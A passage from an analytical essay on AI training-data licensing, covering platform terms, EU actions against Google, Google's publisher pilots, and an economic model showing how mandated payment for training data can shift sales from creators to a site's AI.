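The size of the market may matter more than the wording of the law. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, compares two ways websites have responded to American state laws. Large companies often apply California's privacy rules well beyond California, because the rules protect Californians wherever they travel. Adult websites have instead blocked visitors from states that require age checks. A developer might similarly retrain a model to keep selling it across the European Union, but withdraw it from a small country that also required retraining.

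### Platforms that write their own permission

Some companies seldom have to worry about renewal, because users grant them training rights when signing up. Platforms already had broad licences to show users' posts, and many extended these to AI training without offering users anything in return. According to *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, Meta could start training on American users' posts without specially notifying them, and gave them no way to opt out.

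YouTube shows how this can affect competition. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google in December 2025, partly over YouTube's terms. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* reports that uploaders must let Google train generative AI on their videos without payment, and that YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos. A rival would therefore have to license videos elsewhere and keep renewing those licences, while Google got new videos every day. The Commission hasn't yet decided whether Google broke the law.

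Regulators can also make a platform share its data. In July 2026, the European Union ordered Google to give rivals access to search data, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that both AI chatbots and search engines qualify, and that they will get daily records and five-year access at prices based on cost. A regulated price prevents Google from demanding more once a rival depends on the data. But the order covers search records, so it won't help a rival that wants to train on YouTube videos.

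#### Google's 2026 offer to publishers

Google also has unusual bargaining power over publishers that own their work. It already pays many of them for extra rights to display articles, and sends readers to nearly all of them. In December 2025 it announced a pilot with newspapers including the Guardian and the Washington Post to test AI summaries of their articles in Google News.

The terms became controversial in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026) describes a report by The Information, based on one unnamed source, that Google was asking publishers in the pilot for broad rights to their content, which could include training its models. Publishers that refused would eventually lose their annual Google News fee, because Google planned to end that programme. Google replied that it was expanding its partnerships to explore how AI could attract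 more engaged audiences.

Tying AI training rights to the Google News deal can lower their price. Suppose the farming weekly receives $60,000 a year for Google News and expects granting broad AI rights to cost it $40,000 a year in lost readers. If it could refuse the new rights and keep the old fee, Google would have to pay at least $100,000 a year for both. If refusing means losing the $60,000, the weekly should accept anything above $40,000 in total.

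The publishers were already in a weak position. The Information reported that some had complained of losing as much as half the traffic they got from traditional search, which makes promotion in Google's AI products more valuable to them. According to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026), 400 publications had joined by October 15. It is unclear from that count how many granted training rights, or whether those rights outlast the payments. If they do, a publisher that leaves after a year stops receiving its fee, while Google keeps what its models learned.

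A second Google pilot is easier to leave because publishers can opt out at any time. It pays them when their work contributes significantly to an AI answer. About 100 publishers are taking part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, found that the pilot appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones. Participants see their monthly payment but not how Google calculated it, so they can't easily tell whether leaving would be a mistake.

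### When paying creators reduces their sales

A platform that both sells people's work and trains AI on it has to decide whether to promote that work or the AI's. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) modelled a site like Shutterstock, where customers can buy a picture from a creator or have the site's AI make one. They found that forcing the site to pay for training data can raise creators' incomes while reducing their sales, in some cases to nothing.

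The model has two creators, one better than the other, and customers whose tastes are spread evenly between the two creators' styles. A creator's picture seldom matches a customer's taste exactly, but an AI trained on both creators' work can match it perfectly:

*benefit of a creator's picture = quality − price − mismatch with the customer's taste*

*benefit of an AI picture = AI quality − AI price*

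Each creator's work improves the AI in proportion to the work's quality. The site sets one price for all creators' pictures and another for AI pictures, and gives each creator a share of the revenue from her own sales. Creators then decide whether to stay. If a creator leaves, she takes her training data with her, which makes the AI worse and harder to steer.

If the site doesn't pay for data, the weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs:

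*her share of revenue × number of sales × price ≥ her cost of staying*

The site therefore keeps creators' pictures cheap enough for a creator to sell some. If the site must also share AI revenue, that income covers her costs even if she sells nothing. The site can then raise the price of creators' pictures and move customers to the AI, which earns the site more per picture. The table scales one of the paper's numerical examples to 1,000 customers, with creators receiving 30 percent of revenue.

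| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | None on sale | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $516 | $0 | $7,116 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,604 | $2,773 | $8,135 |
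| Site's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Customers' benefit after paying | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in the last two columns, so the site's pricing causes all the extra displacement. Payment raises the total benefit by about 5 percent, because more customers get pictures that suit them, but the site charges nearly all of them the most they would pay. In this example the site would choose not to pay for data, so creators would get the higher incomes only if a law required the site to pay.

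The threat to leave is powerful here. If the weaker creator left, the site could earn at most $8,575. The AI would then be too similar to the stronger creator's work for both to sell, and she would leave too if the AI took all her customers.

That threat depends on the end-of-term rule. Luo and colleagues assume that a creator's data stops helping the AI when she leaves, and acknowledge that perpetual rights would weaken the site's reason to protect her sales. A rule that banned only new training would have a similar effect until the next model. Creators would then lose the protection in the middle column, and might lose their sales without being paid for their data.

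The model's limit of two creators also matters, because a real site has many thousands and would lose little if one ordinary photographer left. Whether or not it paid for data, the site would have little reason to protect that photographer's sales unless a large group could leave together. The model also assumes that the AI earns nothing without creators' work, but a developer with plenty of openly licensed pictures might manage well enough.

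Some other changes matter less. The weaker creator still loses all her sales if the AI takes moderate effort to steer, but regains some if it takes a lot. Dividing AI revenue according to each creator's contribution to quality moves money from the weaker to the stronger without changing what customers buy, at least when both creators' work is equally useful for training relative to its quality. Luo and colleagues leave open whether creators would keep making new pictures in the long run.

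Payment from the site also makes withdrawing less attractive. In the last column, the weaker creator earns her whole income from AI training. She could still opt out, but she would lose that income and gain no sales.

### A veto over data and authority over deployment

A revocable licence lets contributors withdraw their data, but the developer still decides where to deploy the model. This limits the licence as a way to influence how AI is used, which is how its supporters sometimes see it. If a novelist withdraws her books because a developer sells its model to the military, the developer can leave them out of the next release and keep selling to the military.

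Her threat would change the developer's mind only if losing the data cost more than giving up the contract:

*the developer gives up the use if cost of losing the data > profit from the use*

If the military contract earns $50 million, the twelve farming weeklies couldn't stop it even by withdrawing together at a planned release, because losing all of them would cost the developer only $12 million. If the licence instead required an extra training run, a single weekly could threaten the developer with a $255 million bill and might well stop the contract.

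But every other licensor with the same clause would have the same power. If a developer had 300 such licensors, and each had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a particular use, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one would object. One might object to military work and another to medical advice on abortion. A company could also threaten to withdraw its data unless the developer stopped the model from repeating criticism of the company. Patients, job applicants and others affected by the model would have no such veto unless they owned some of the data.

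A condition on use is a more precise tool because it gives contributors authority over one specified use without letting them threaten the whole model over other uses. A voice actor could license her recordings on the condition that nobody uses the model for political advertising, and the developer could decide before training whether to accept. The rights holders in the Norwegian study did something similar by ruling out any release of the models. Enforcing such a condition still requires some way to find out what the developer is doing.

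The right to end a licence often belongs to someone other than the person who objects to it. HarperCollins's authors could each refuse to take part, but the users who wrote Reddit's posts can't end Reddit's licences. A record label may withdraw a singer's recordings to get a better price, or renew a licence the singer would rather end. Trustees would at least owe their members a legal duty, though members who disagreed about military work would still need some way to settle the disagreement. The farming weekly's publisher would decide whether to renew in 2030, and a columnist who objected could stop the renewal only if her contract with the publisher gave her that right.
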